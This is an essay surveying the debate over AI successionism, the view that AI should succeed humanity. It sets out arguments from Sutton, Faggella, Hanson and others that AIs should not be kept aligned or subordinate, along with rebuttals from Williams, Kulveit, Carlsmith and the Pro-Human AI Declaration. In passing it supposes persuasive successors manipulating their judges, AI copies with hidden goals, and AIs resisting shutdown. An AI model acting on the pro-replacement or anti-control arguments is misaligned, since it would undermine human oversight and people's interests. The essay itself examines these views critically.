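Faggella wants people to work out what would make a successor worthy before anyone builds one, a condition his critics often leave out. He calls the present race to build AI reckless and thinks humanity may not be ready for what it is making. In his view, a machine that arrived too early would be an unworthy successor.

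The two traits that the second premise requires don't guarantee goodness, since a conscious tyrant who never stopped inventing new pleasures for itself would have both. Only the "gladly prefer" test excludes the tyrant, and its result depends on who is judging. Sutton and Steve Bannon, for example, would not gladly prefer the same beings. A very persuasive successor could also pass by changing its judges' minds.

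Undiscovered values raise a further problem, because nobody could check a successor's claim to have discovered one. Suppose a superintelligence reports, after a thousand years of thought, that the highest good is counting grains of sand. It might be right, or it might have valued counting sand from the start, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows. A successionist can fairly reply that people have faced this problem before. Many slave-owners could not see what was wrong with slavery, and someone with a better grasp of morality would have seemed mad to them. But opponents of slavery could change minds by appealing to things the owners already valued, such as their own freedom. If the successor can persuade people in the same way, it doesn't need to take control first.

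The race between companies makes a worthy successor less likely by Faggella's own standard. A company that stops to study whether its model is conscious will fall behind one that doesn't, and customers pay for useful work, not for new forms of experience. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), an OpenAI employee who posts as roon remarks that organisations, whatever their original goal, end up speeding the machines' arrival and giving more of themselves to them. Faggella sees the danger, and according to Robison, who covered one of his events for Wired, he said that the big technology firms no longer want to discuss AI's possible downsides because they are competing to build it.

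Verdon and Larry Page take the opposite view of competition. According to The Nation (2026), Page imagines many kinds of intelligence competing for resources until "the best would win". This makes "best" mean whatever wins. Faggella needs a different meaning, because otherwise asking whether a successor is worthy would be pointless. So the two camps would give governments opposite advice, even though both want machines to succeed humanity.

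### Alignment with values nobody has found yet

Most researchers regard an AI that departs from human values as a failure of alignment, but many successionists think the failure would be an AI that kept the values of the early twenty-first century for ever. Robison reports that one speaker at Faggella's symposium called for "cosmic alignment", in which developers would build AI able to "seek out deeper, more universal values we haven't yet discovered" rather than write human preferences into it.

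Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition also aims at values that nobody has yet worked out. But his machine would start from the minds of living people and work out what they would want if they knew more, so the values would still be theirs, however strange they looked. Cosmic alignment aims at whatever is truly valuable, and if that turned out to have no place for humans, an aligned machine would act accordingly. The proposal therefore assumes that some values are independent of anyone's wishes, and that a machine would both discover them and adopt them as its goals, though it might discover them without adopting them.

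Sutton opposes strict alignment for more political reasons. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that, at a 2023 conference, Sutton called it arrogant to assume that human goals are the best ones and asked who has the authority to define them. People with different goals manage to live together, and he thinks people and AIs could too. He would not give this freedom to a self-driving car, but he thinks people should treat some advanced AIs more as citizens than as tools, and that it would be wrong to keep powerful AIs as slaves.

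On that occasion Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Sutton that history contains virtually no cases of cleverer beings exterminating less clever ones. The dodo is a counterexample, and there are many others, though people seldom meant to wipe those animals out. Sutton replied that he too was looking for ways to avoid domination. Yet according to the fourth step of his argument, the cleverest end up with power. People usually live together peacefully because none of them is strong enough to ignore the rest.

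The successors would have an alignment problem of their own. Sutton told Patel that an AI might send out copies of itself to learn things and then absorb what they had learned. That knowledge could contain viruses or "hidden goals" that would warp or destroy the original. If even a superintelligence can't be sure of its own copies, it seems hasty for humans to stop worrying about AIs they have only just built.

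People who like the idea of undiscovered values can leave room for moral discoveries without trusting the first AI that claims to have made one. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect, but only once the AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. Joe Carlsmith, as a guest on Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, went less far. He pictured the worthy successor as a wiser civilisation rather than a single being, with AI as a set of tools that might make us better philosophers.

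The table sets four imaginary successors against the four arguments.

| Successor | Evolutionary descent | Thermodynamics | Welfare | Faggella's higher goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy machines that make paperclips for ever | Passes | Passes, if they spread | Passes | Fails, because they discover nothing |
| Brilliant scientists with no consciousness | Passes | Passes, though Verdon and bayeslord expect them to lose | Fails, unless achievement counts without experience | Fails |
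| Contented machines that use little energy and never change | Passes | Fails | Passes, though a larger population might be better still | Fails |
| A conscious tyrant with endless new pleasures | Passes | Passes, if it spreads | Depends on how its subjects live | Has both traits, but few would gladly prefer it |

All of these successors would be our evolutionary descendants, so descent can't help anyone choose between them. Tegmark considers the unconscious scientists the worst future, but their makers might mistake them for the greatest success in the history of AI. Robison reports that another speaker at the symposium had a similar worry, arguing that if consciousness is "the home of value", building AI before understanding consciousness is a dangerous gamble. That speaker wanted both people and machines to learn to pursue "the good", but people disagree about what that is.

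### How many people believe this?

Page is the most powerful person associated with successionism, but much of what the public knows of his opinions comes from people who disagreed with him. Accounts of the 2015 birthday party mainly concern his quarrel with Elon Musk. The Nation reports his view that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if we let digital minds be free, but the wording comes from Max Tegmark's summary of Page's side of an argument in *Life 3.0*. Page also imagines humans merging with machines, so it isn't clear that he expects people to disappear.

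Sutton has publicly made the case for a posthuman successor for years, and Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky did so decades ago. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports that David A. Price, in an essay for the Wall Street Journal, called people in the industry who hold such views the "cheerful apocalyptics".

Faggella held "Worthy Successor" symposia on this view in San Francisco and New York in 2025. About 100 guests came to the San Francisco event, in a mansion worth $30 million, and he told Robison beforehand that it would be "very much focused on posthuman transition". But guests and speakers don't all share his opinions. Carlsmith doesn't, and Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, insisted at one of the symposia that AI could be "just a tool for us".

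That scene opens Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (28 May 2026), in which Sigal Samuel argues that successionism is not a fringe view and calls for a new humanism before the successionists win. Samuel is right if "fringe" means without influence, because the view's supporters include a co-founder of Google and one of the inventors of modern reinforcement learning. Even a few supporters can make an idea influential if they are the people who decide what to build.

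If "fringe" means rare, the evidence is much thinner. A room of 100 invited guests is weak evidence about the many thousands of people who work on AI, and reporters tend to write about the most startling opinions they hear. An estimate circulating online that 5 to 10% of people in AI development would accept our replacement seems to rest on personal impressions rather than a poll. People who look for successionists will meet more of them than a random sample would contain. But some people may hide a view that would horrify their neighbours, which would make such an estimate too low.

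Support for a posthuman successor can easily look more common than it is. In late 2026, Axios reported that people inside Anthropic commonly believe humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI, a position that critics call "handoverism". In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes in full, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to say that he wanted to surrender human free will to AI, and "a terrible idea" to turn government over to it. Even if Axios was right about the staff, handing over decisions is different from succession. Someone might want an AI to govern because they expect it to look after people for ever, and a successionist might oppose a handover to an AI they considered unworthy.

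A useful survey would ask separately whether people think AI is likely to replace humanity, whether they could accept a peaceful replacement, and whether anyone should aim for one. Sutton would say yes to the first two questions, and probably to the third. Many frightened safety researchers would say yes only to the first. Barnett might accept some peaceful replacements but doesn't want developers to aim for one. All of them would answer yes if a poll asked only whether AI will "succeed" humanity.

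*The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts that the number of successionists will grow. It argues that AI progress and its dangers are painful to think about, and that people will be drawn to any ideology that recasts our replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that successionism is false, since a comforting belief can also be true. If the argument is right, successionism should spread fastest among people who expect superintelligence soon and feel that they can't stop it, which a repeated survey could test.

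## The case for keeping humans in charge

Someone can believe that machines will one day live better lives than ours and still want people to run the world. Successionists mostly argue from what would be best overall, while their opponents ask who that outcome would be best for and whether anyone has the right to bring it about.

The philosopher Bernard Williams worked out the most careful version of the first reply, though he wasn't writing about AI. *The Human Prejudice* discusses people who feel insignificant when they think about the size of the universe. Williams thinks they mistakenly conclude that human life has failed a test of cosmic importance, when no such test exists. He argues that the universe has no point of view, so human life can only be important to someone, and it is plainly important to us.

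If Williams is right, Verdon's "will of the universe" does not exist. Faggella's undiscovered goods might exist, but they would be good for the successor that enjoyed them, and that doesn't explain why we should let it replace us.

Williams claims only that humans matter more to us than other animals do, not that they matter more in any absolute sense. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent or self-aware they are.

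### The charge of speciesism

The philosopher Peter Singer calls this kind of preference a prejudice. He popularized the term "speciesism", which Richard Ryder coined in the 1970s, for a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others. Critics of speciesism, as *Science and Speciesism* explains, hold that comparable interests deserve equal consideration, whatever species has them. This doesn't require equal treatment, since pigs, for example, have no interest in voting. But it does mean that if a pig and a child feel the same pain, the pig's pain counts as much as the child's.

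The argument is hard to dismiss. Most people who are asked why it is worse to kill a person than a mouse will mention something that persons can do, such as reason, make plans or know that they will die. But a newborn baby can do less of this than a chimpanzee, and a machine may one day do more of it than any human. Replying "but the baby is human" names a group instead of giving a reason, just as a racist does by saying "but he's white". If an AI dreaded shutdown as much as we dread death, equal consideration would give its dread the same weight as ours, and a billion such AIs would count for a great deal.

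Williams replies that the two attitudes work differently. Racists who are challenged usually give further reasons, for example about intelligence, and those reasons are false. People who say "she's a human being" seldom give any further reason. Williams admits that this doesn't clear them of prejudice, and may only mean that the prejudice is very deep. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that a racist could also stop at "he's white". Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that Williams was describing how people actually think, which is true but doesn't justify the attitude.

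Williams makes a stronger argument when he asks his critics why reason or self-awareness should matter, and not, say, the astonishing variety of insects. If they answer that we happen to care about reason, then we also happen to care about being human. If they answer that a world containing reason is simply better, they are relying on cosmic importance after all.

Williams makes loyalty to our species a respectable starting point but not a required one, so Singer can start somewhere else. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of notes on the essay, points out that rejecting speciesism doesn't require a cosmic viewpoint either. A person can decide, from an entirely human point of view, that other creatures matter just as much.

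Singer and others often appeal to an impartial observer who gives everyone's feelings equal weight. Williams thinks that anyone who took on all the world's suffering, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that the observer would take in the world's happiness too. Grau suggests that no amount of happiness would console a sane person in that position. But an observer doesn't have to feel every pain to weigh it. A doctor deciding which of forty casualties to treat first would do the job worse if she felt all their injuries.

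Savulescu also calls species membership arbitrary. If we found out that half of our fellow humans had always been made of silicon, we probably wouldn't mind much, so Savulescu concludes that biology can't be what we care about. Grau agrees about the silicon people but thinks they would still be human in the sense that matters, because we are loyal to humankind as we ordinarily understand it, whatever its chemistry. This reply defends Williams's argument but makes it harder to use against machines, because uploaded people might well count as human in the everyday sense, and so might an AI that had grown up in somebody's family.

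Williams ends with a story about aliens who are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they offer to rid us of this attachment painlessly. Some people would collaborate and others would resist. Williams then supposes that the aliens conclude things will never go well here until we are gone. He says the only question left seems to be "Which side are you on?", and he doubts that a collaborator who trusts only universal principles could be sure of refusing to go along.

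Singer answered, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He would accept the removal of our species if it were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, though he finds it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could ever conclude that it was. Savulescu accepts that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line."

### Preferring one's own

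Unlike Williams's aliens, who arrive uninvited, AIs will exist only if people build them. This makes it easier to refuse to let AIs replace humans without denying that an AI could matter as much as a person.

Nina Panickssery (2025), in *Why I am not a successionist*, prefers humans to machines as she prefers her family to strangers. She doesn't try to prove that humans are worth more, and she agrees that a definition of value that requires biological bodies would be hard to justify. She would never choose to kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she thinks successionists ask her to welcome something similar for the whole species.

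Panickssery says that biology has hardwired this preference for humans into her. One reader replied that biology had also given him a strong urge to hurt people who oppose him, and that he works hard to suppress it. An instinct can be natural and still be bad, so a better test is how acting on it affects others. Loving one's own children is harmless unless it leads someone to take food from other children to feed them. Similarly, a preference for humans is a better reason for refusing to be replaced than for mistreating AIs that already exist.

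Another reader argued that the preference wrongs nobody as long as the successors don't exist, because a merely possible AI has no wishes to frustrate. On this view, called the procreation asymmetry, it can be bad to create a miserable being, but it isn't bad to leave a happy one uncreated. The first reader objected that such beings would be glad to exist if we created them, and that this ought to count. Shiller's case for artificial replacement depends on this counting heavily. Someone who accepts the asymmetry can give every existing AI's interests full weight and still see no duty to make room for billions more.

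Panickssery also worries about AI that many people would consider well aligned. One of her readers imagined that most of humanity, after long reflection, might decide that having an unenhanced child is abuse. An AI that served humanity's extrapolated wishes might then forbid people from having such children. Panickssery answered that an aligned AI can be a serious threat to anyone whose values differ enough from those of whoever aligns it, and that many supposedly good outcomes would take away people's agency.

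### Consent

In an appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues against replacing humanity on the grounds of consent. Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so in practice replacing humanity would mainly require force or trickery, and neither would make it right. Kulveit adds that people alive now have no right to choose extinction on behalf of everyone who might come later, or against the wishes of the ancestors who struggled to get us here.

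The appeal to ancestors and later generations is the weaker part of the argument. Many of our ancestors would have objected just as strongly to giving women the vote. People who will never exist can't refuse consent, and if possible humans have a claim on us, possible posthumans may have one too.

The point about living people is much stronger, though nobody consents to the next generation of humans either. Everyone now alive will leave the world to people who may reject everything their elders stood for. But the living have some influence over the next generation, because they raise and teach its members and write the laws it inherits. Most people would lose that influence if a few companies designed humanity's successors.

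A requirement of consent acts as a veto, which favours the status quo. Someone with a fatal disease that a superintelligence might cure hasn't consented to wait for the cure, and may die waiting. That is a serious complaint against a long delay to AI, but it supports better medicine, which doesn't require giving AI control of the planet. The objection from consent also fails if everyone really did choose to be replaced. The question is then whether they chose freely, which would be hard to establish if a superintelligence had advised them.

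### No way back

People who keep control can still hand it over later, but once they do, they may have no way to get it back if they regret it. *Unpicking Extinction* reports that Bostrom wants to put off irreversible changes until we are collectively wiser, to preserve this ability to choose later, which he calls "option value".

The earlier example, with 100 points for a human future and 300 or nothing for a machine one, shows how much the option could be worth. If the chance that the machines are conscious is one in two, handing over now is worth 150 points on average. If people wait until they know, they will hand over only to conscious machines, so they can expect 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 100 = 200 points. Waiting is better as long as the delay reduces that value by less than a quarter.

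The advantage of waiting shrinks as people become more confident that the machines are conscious. At a 90% chance of consciousness, waiting is worth 280 and handing over now is worth 270, so handing over now would be better if the delay reduced the value of waiting by even 4%. Waiting also helps only if people learn something and then act on it. If nobody can ever tell whether a machine is conscious, they will not learn the answer however long they wait.

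Kulveit thinks people could use the time to become wiser, as individuals and as a society. A much more competent humanity might still decide to hand over control, but it would do so after reflection, whereas today competition between companies could lead to a handover that people hadn't chosen.

Permanent human control would also restrict future choices. A law forbidding any transfer of power to AI would bind people who might have good reasons to transfer it, though a later parliament could repeal the law.

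### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the Future of Life Institute and its allies turned these arguments into demands. One version carries the heading "New Orleans, Jan 26-28, 2026" and names no individual drafters. In that version, the Institute alone signed the preamble, and the signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles that follow. The March version has 33 principles in five parts:

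- **Keeping humans in charge.** People should be able to understand, override and promptly shut down powerful AI. Nobody should develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support.
- **Avoiding concentration of power.** There should be no AI monopolies or government bailouts, the public should share the gains, and major changes to work and society need democratic support.
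- **Protecting the human experience.** AI should not supplant family, friendship or faith communities, and developers should test chatbots for harm to mental health before release.
- **Human agency and liberty.** People should control their personal data, and AI should not weaken its users' abilities or become a legal person.
- **Responsibility and accountability for AI companies.** Companies should be liable for defects, and executives should face criminal penalties if their systems cause catastrophic harm.

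The preamble includes the sentence "An influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself." One of the two links at the foot of the New Orleans version leads to Sam Altman's post about merging with machines, so the drafters probably had Altman partly in mind. The word "altering" makes the charge much broader than successionism, since every transhumanist wants to alter humanity in some way. Yet Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed the declaration, although MIRI's leaders hope for transhumanist futures. Signers who endorse only the spirit of the principles can disagree about what should happen once superintelligence is safe.

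The signers include Stuart Russell, David Krueger, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. The organisations include teachers' and actors' unions, evangelical groups and many tiny firms, and the published list names more than a dozen of them twice. In a separate attached statement, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American trade union movement, calls for workers to help decide when and how employers use AI, and warns against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable.

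The principle on personhood matters most to the dispute over speciesism. Under it, no AI may become a legal person, and developers should not build AIs "such that they deserve personhood". The second rule is meant to address Singer's worry by keeping such AIs from being built. But if somebody built one anyway, the first rule would still bar it from the status it deserved, and the charge of speciesism would then be hard to answer.

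The drafters don't define "control", which takes more than an off switch. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Having resources isn't enough, since a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry. If a city depends on AI for its food, officials may have a working off switch, but if using it would starve the city, they have lost much of their control even though no AI has disobeyed them. It also matters who has control. A company might direct its AI perfectly while everyone else loses influence, which explains why the drafters treat monopoly and superintelligence as parts of the same problem.

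#### The poll

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) accompanied the declaration. An online survey on 19 and 20 February asked 1,004 likely US voters to choose between two visions. In Statement A, AI serves people and does not replace them, humans stay in charge, and society prevents power from becoming concentrated. Children, relationships and privacy get strong protection, and companies are held accountable for harm. In Statement B, AI advances fast without heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets determine what works.

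Respondents preferred Statement A to Statement B by 80% to 10%. The margin was larger among Harris voters, but Trump voters also preferred Statement A, by 73% to 14%. On superintelligence, 69% agreed that development should stop until there is a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, and 9% disagreed. The remaining 22% presumably had no firm view.

The result is too lopsided to be explained by sampling error. The margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, about what a simple random sample of 435 people would give, because the pollsters weighted some answers more heavily to match the electorate. The wording is a bigger problem. Statement A combines at least half a dozen attractive promises, so someone who cared only about protecting children would choose it. No statement suited a voter who wanted both fast progress and human control.

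The poll also can't show how many Americans reject successionism, because nobody in Statement B proposes to replace humanity. A fairer question would describe a peaceful, gradual succession and give the reasons for and against it. Most people might still say no, but a campaign that commissions a poll to test its own principles has little reason to include the hardest test of them.

### Humanist superintelligence

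Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, also signed the declaration, although he leads a team that is trying to build superintelligence. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he calls the team's goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people. He distinguishes containing an AI (securing and controlling it) from aligning it (making it care enough about humans not to harm them). Because a superintelligence could keep improving itself, he thinks its makers would have to do both forever, and he says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how they could.

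He proposes that developers avoid building that kind of system and instead make AIs for particular fields, with limits on how much they can do by themselves. In medicine, one of his examples, Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of the difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine sets its readers, while human doctors solved about 20%. Such an AI could be far better than people at diagnosis without having any goals outside medicine.

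This would rule out an all-purpose AI that improves itself without limit and arrives at its own goals. It would also rule out treating advanced AIs as fellow citizens, as Sutton hopes we will, or accepting any successor to humanity, however worthy. Suleyman wants humanity to stay "at the top of the food chain", and in a version of the essay for Project Syndicate, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he writes that AI must "forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity". "Forever" goes further than the consent and option-value arguments, which would let people change their minds. Justifying it would take something more like Williams's loyalty to the species, or a belief that no machine could ever deserve better than subordination.

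A set of AIs that each excel in one field is not superintelligence in the usual sense, which may explain how Suleyman can sign a call to prohibit superintelligence while promising to build it. But his first example, a companion that helps everyone learn, plan and get through the day, doesn't seem limited to any one field. "On humanity's team" is also an ambitious description of a commercial product, given that the video company's assistant served its customer well at the expense of the viewers.

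Microsoft has business reasons for the project. *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (Axios, 2025) reports that the project followed a renegotiated deal with OpenAI and signalled that Microsoft meant to catch up in the race. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company has promised to put human control ahead of maximum capability. That promise will be hardest to keep when a less scrupulous rival is ahead, and Suleyman concedes that less safe systems could develop faster.

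### Changing without being replaced

Religious believers can reject Williams's starting point and reach a similar conclusion. Williams himself says that if God takes a special interest in the fate of humanity, it has absolute importance. On 15 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV signed an encyclical, a formal letter on church teaching, about protecting the human person in the age of AI. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that the date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers. The anniversary links AI to an older Catholic concern that neither new machinery nor its owners should determine what human beings are worth. An argument from God's concern for humanity will not persuade atheists, but they can support the same laws as believers for different reasons.

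Neither religion nor loyalty to the species settles how much humans may change. Sigal Samuel, whose Vox essay calls for a new humanism, agrees with Williams that value is always value to someone. But Samuel accepts that people won't look the same in a thousand or a million years, and thinks classical humanism gives no good way to decide which changes to welcome. The philosopher Shannon Vallor draws on José Ortega y Gasset's idea that human beings have no fixed nature and must keep making themselves. She argues in *The AI Mirror* that today's AI can trap us in old patterns when we need to choose new ones, because it learns from records of what people have already done. On this view, replacing humans would be wrong even if human nature is not sacred, because it would end the work of deciding what to become.

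Panickssery suggests a test for acceptable change. Each generation should come from the one before and endorse the next, with no point at which anyone is replaced. She thinks our own evolution from apes passes. She contrasts it with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, then peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She thinks she might even accept editing herself, gene by gene, into her own remote descendant, if she could seriously reflect on and endorse each step.

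One difficulty is that people's endorsement of a change can depend on when they give it. A reader who now fully approves of how he changed between 2010 and 2025 told Panickssery that he had fought the changes for months and that his 2010 self would have been horrified by the result. Counting only the approval of later selves would allow almost any change, including one that made people love their replacements, while giving earlier selves a veto would prevent almost anyone from growing up. Panickssery's rule relies on small steps to avoid this problem, but many small steps can still lead to an outcome that nobody would have chosen at the start.

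### Why the idea spreads among developers

Most of Kulveit's essay is about why successionism catches on. Kulveit treats ideas as things that mutate, compete and spread, whether or not they are true. Ideas can spread by relieving a conflict between things people already believe, and AI developers have several such conflicts. Most of them know the argument that minds far more powerful than ours might escape our control, but they are helping to build such minds and want to see themselves as good people. They value human achievement but may be about to make it obsolete, and they grew up believing that technological progress makes life better.

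Successionism relieves all of this at once, because it lets developers see themselves as heroes who are building humanity's rightful heir and have nothing to dread. Kulveit expects the attraction to be strongest among people close to the work, and to grow as human-level AI gets closer. People more commonly make themselves feel better by deciding that the risk is low, or that good people should build this AI before others do.

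The attitudes and beliefs behind the ideology already exist, including contempt for humans as "dumb apes", guilt about the environment, and the beliefs that AIs are our children and that history is moving in a fixed direction. Campaigns against racism also contribute, because they make it sound noble to denounce prejudice against machines. Chatbots may help too, since users may protect one that persuades them it is conscious, though companies have a commercial reason to make their AIs seem harmless and content to serve.

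Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous but deliberately leaves the rebuttals to the appendix. One reader called it bad form to explain opponents' beliefs psychologically before answering their arguments, and said that someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety. Such an essay could easily point out that people who fear an AI catastrophe also get to see themselves as heroes, in a small group that saw the danger before everyone else. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about ideas of doom, and some notes for an essay on them.

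A comforting belief can still be true, but Kulveit's explanation may weaken one kind of evidence for successionism, the number of clever people in AI who favour it. Suppose 30% of developers would become successionists if the view were right, and 30% would also do so if it were wrong. Learning that 30% are successionists then shouldn't change our opinion of the view. If only 10% would become successionists were the view wrong, the same discovery would triple the odds that it was right. Shiller's argument doesn't depend on how many people believe it, so it still needs an answer.

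Kulveit's account also needs testing. People who already admire machines may be more likely to work on them, which would make successionism common among developers even if the job changed nobody's mind. Surveying researchers before their first job in AI and again some years later could distinguish the two explanations. If Kulveit is right, many should have moved towards successionism in between.

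The same reasoning applies to loyalty to humanity. Evolution would probably have made us favour our own kind whether or not we deserved it, so the strength of that feeling is no evidence that humans matter more than other beings. Panickssery can accept this, because she claims only a preference. It is a bigger problem for anyone who offers the feeling as proof that humans are objectively superior.

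## Positions between human control and replacement

Robin Hanson thinks evolution gives people a better reason to side with AI than with their own kind, even though it may have taught them to prefer humans. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, however strange, and he counts AIs among ours. He compares stopping them to banning space travel in case settlers one day outnumber the people on Earth and attack them. People on Earth may have a side to defend once there are settlers, but before then a ban only determines which descendants will exist.

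Hanson has another argument that doesn't rely on natural selection, which has no more moral authority here than it had in Sutton's case for succession. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says that our descendants were never going to share our values, even without AI. Human cultures can differ enormously, and over the past 100,000 years they have changed at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy. Hanson expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years do now. People would live to see a more powerful generation whose values were as foreign to them as ours would be to an eleventh-century monk.

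Hanson therefore thinks that people who insist on "aligned" AI are demanding more control over future values than any generation has ever had. He takes "aligned" to mean "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled", and attributes the demand to an instinctive fear of strangers. He wants AIs to be free to change, but doesn't want anyone to plan humanity's replacement. He hopes that older minds can retire and live off their investments, though he admits this is far from assured. He concedes that a single AI that suddenly conquered the world would be less likely than a society of AIs to respect obsolete humans' property. One reader pointed out that his list of differences between the two futures doesn't highlight the death of all humans.

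Hanson was confident in 2023 partly because developers frequently monitor and test AI agents, so a turn against people would be a sudden and radical change. This is less reassuring since the attack on Hugging Face.

### Carlsmith's reply

Joe Carlsmith examines the charge in his essay series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". As he reconstructs it, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill and steal, and to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks both beliefs are false, so he concludes that the extra fear is just favouritism towards one's own group.

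Carlsmith first defends Yudkowsky and his allies against their critics. They don't care that AIs are made of silicon, he says, and most would gladly count the welfare of an AI that could be happy. Some differences also justify fear. If Bob likes to murder people and you don't, you may try to stop him. Even the most tolerant ethics has to draw lines. For example, you may own a laptop but not a slave, and a toy that can say a candidate's name shouldn't get a vote.

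He also thinks Hanson assumes too quickly that AIs will resemble us. Companies will train AIs to fit into human jobs, but an AI can do a human's job without having a human's values. Laws against murder and theft may also stop protecting people if AIs hold most of the hard power.

Carlsmith has more sympathy for the claim about future humans. If Hanson is right that human values, left alone, would drift until our descendants made a world containing nothing we would value, then anyone who wants the future to be good has a reason to control it more. Hanson replies that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't set our values for us. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test because a civilisation devoted to causing suffering would also be glad that nobody had prevented it. Verdon's appeal to our ancestors fails for the same reason.

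He suggests asking whether the Greeks would be glad if they understood us fully. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps he would change his mind after a long enough conversation. If so, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that values change mainly because people reason better. If Hanson is right, the Greeks might still be horrified by us after full reflection, and we should expect to be horrified by our descendants. He then needs some other reason for us to welcome descendants who horrify us.

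Influencing future values also differs from brainwashing. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Someone diverts the boulder to another button, which will create Bill, who believes in moral duties. This does not tamper with Sally's mind, because she never existed.

Even so, Carlsmith remains uncomfortable with trying to control what later beings will value. In the next essay he argues that Yudkowsky's own idea of the "fragility of value" should increase this discomfort. This is the claim that a very powerful agent with slightly wrong goals would create almost nothing of worth. Two goals can agree about all the options people normally face, but a powerful agent searches a far larger set for the most extreme option, and there the goals may disagree. Carlsmith borrows an example from Scott Alexander. Nearly all moral systems approve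 of giving to charity, but one taken to its limit might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while another might have everyone sing hymns for ever.

But people's values also differ from one another. Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future include one in which people never feel bored and repeat the best possible experience for eternity. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with that. If small differences in values are fatal, those friends and everyone else are as dangerous as a paperclip maximiser. People might not even be able to trust their own later selves, since falling in love or reading a moving book could change their values. Someone who followed this reasoning to its end would conclude that the future can be good only if they become dictator at once.

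Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts this conclusion. Carlsmith thinks plenty of people would create a much better future than one full of paperclips, and that we should be wary of judging anyone, human or AI, by what they would do with the whole universe. If the argument from fragile value proves too much about humans, it may also prove too much about some AIs, though humans at least share bodies, genes and upbringings.

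On this view, people owe consideration to any mind that can suffer or be happy, whatever it is made of. Carlsmith fears humanity will get this "horribly wrong", and thinks people who worry about AI risk give too little attention to the conflict between protecting themselves and treating AIs well. But he says that tolerance "has never been a blank check", so people can owe an AI kindness without having to give it power.

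### Successors on conditions

Scott Alexander's conditions for a successor are consciousness, individuality, an interest in things like art and philosophy, and no takeover by force. These would be hard to meet by accident. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, he expects the default outcome to fall somewhere between a civilisation of friendly robots and a cloud of tiny machines that turns the galaxy into paperclips.

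Each condition is in doubt for different reasons. Perhaps anything clever enough to outcompete us would be conscious, but consciousness might occur in only a few of the useful ways to process information. Alexander notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, which AIs lack. This is weak evidence, since nobody knows whether the waves produce consciousness or merely accompany it in brains like ours. Individuality seems more likely, because millions of copies of a model already run separately, but many copies working together might resemble a hive mind more than a nation.

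Some curiosity would survive even in a paperclip maximiser, because it has to study physics to make better paperclip machines. But it has no use for music, which may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work. If art comes mostly from people's wish to impress one another, AIs with a different sense of self might never make any. Developers who train an AI hard for one purpose could remove interests like these without noticing.

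Alexander bases the rule against force on basic rights to life, liberty and property. He argues that people who resist an invasion by superior aliens aren't speciesists, just as a Native American who didn't want English colonists to wipe out Native Americans was not a racist. Strictly applied, the rule, which is the last condition, would stop even AIs that met all the others from replacing anyone who wanted to stay and had the means to do so. AIs could outnumber humans and settle the galaxy, as they do in Alexander's optimistic story, but humans would disappear only if people stopped having children.

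Alexander concludes that making a successor worth having takes the same kind of work as making one that people could trust to decide humanity's fate. This may be only partly true, because a method that reliably stops an AI from using force would not help its makers determine whether it was conscious.

### Merging with the machines

Sam Altman's 2017 essay proposed that humans and AIs merge, which would avoid a choice between them. He predicted that we would be "the first species ever to design our own descendants", and preferred merging to fading away. In other remarks collected by The Nation, he said a merge might begin with people becoming close friends with a chatbot. The "full-on-crazy version" was uploading, which he told the New Yorker he would love. In 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly".

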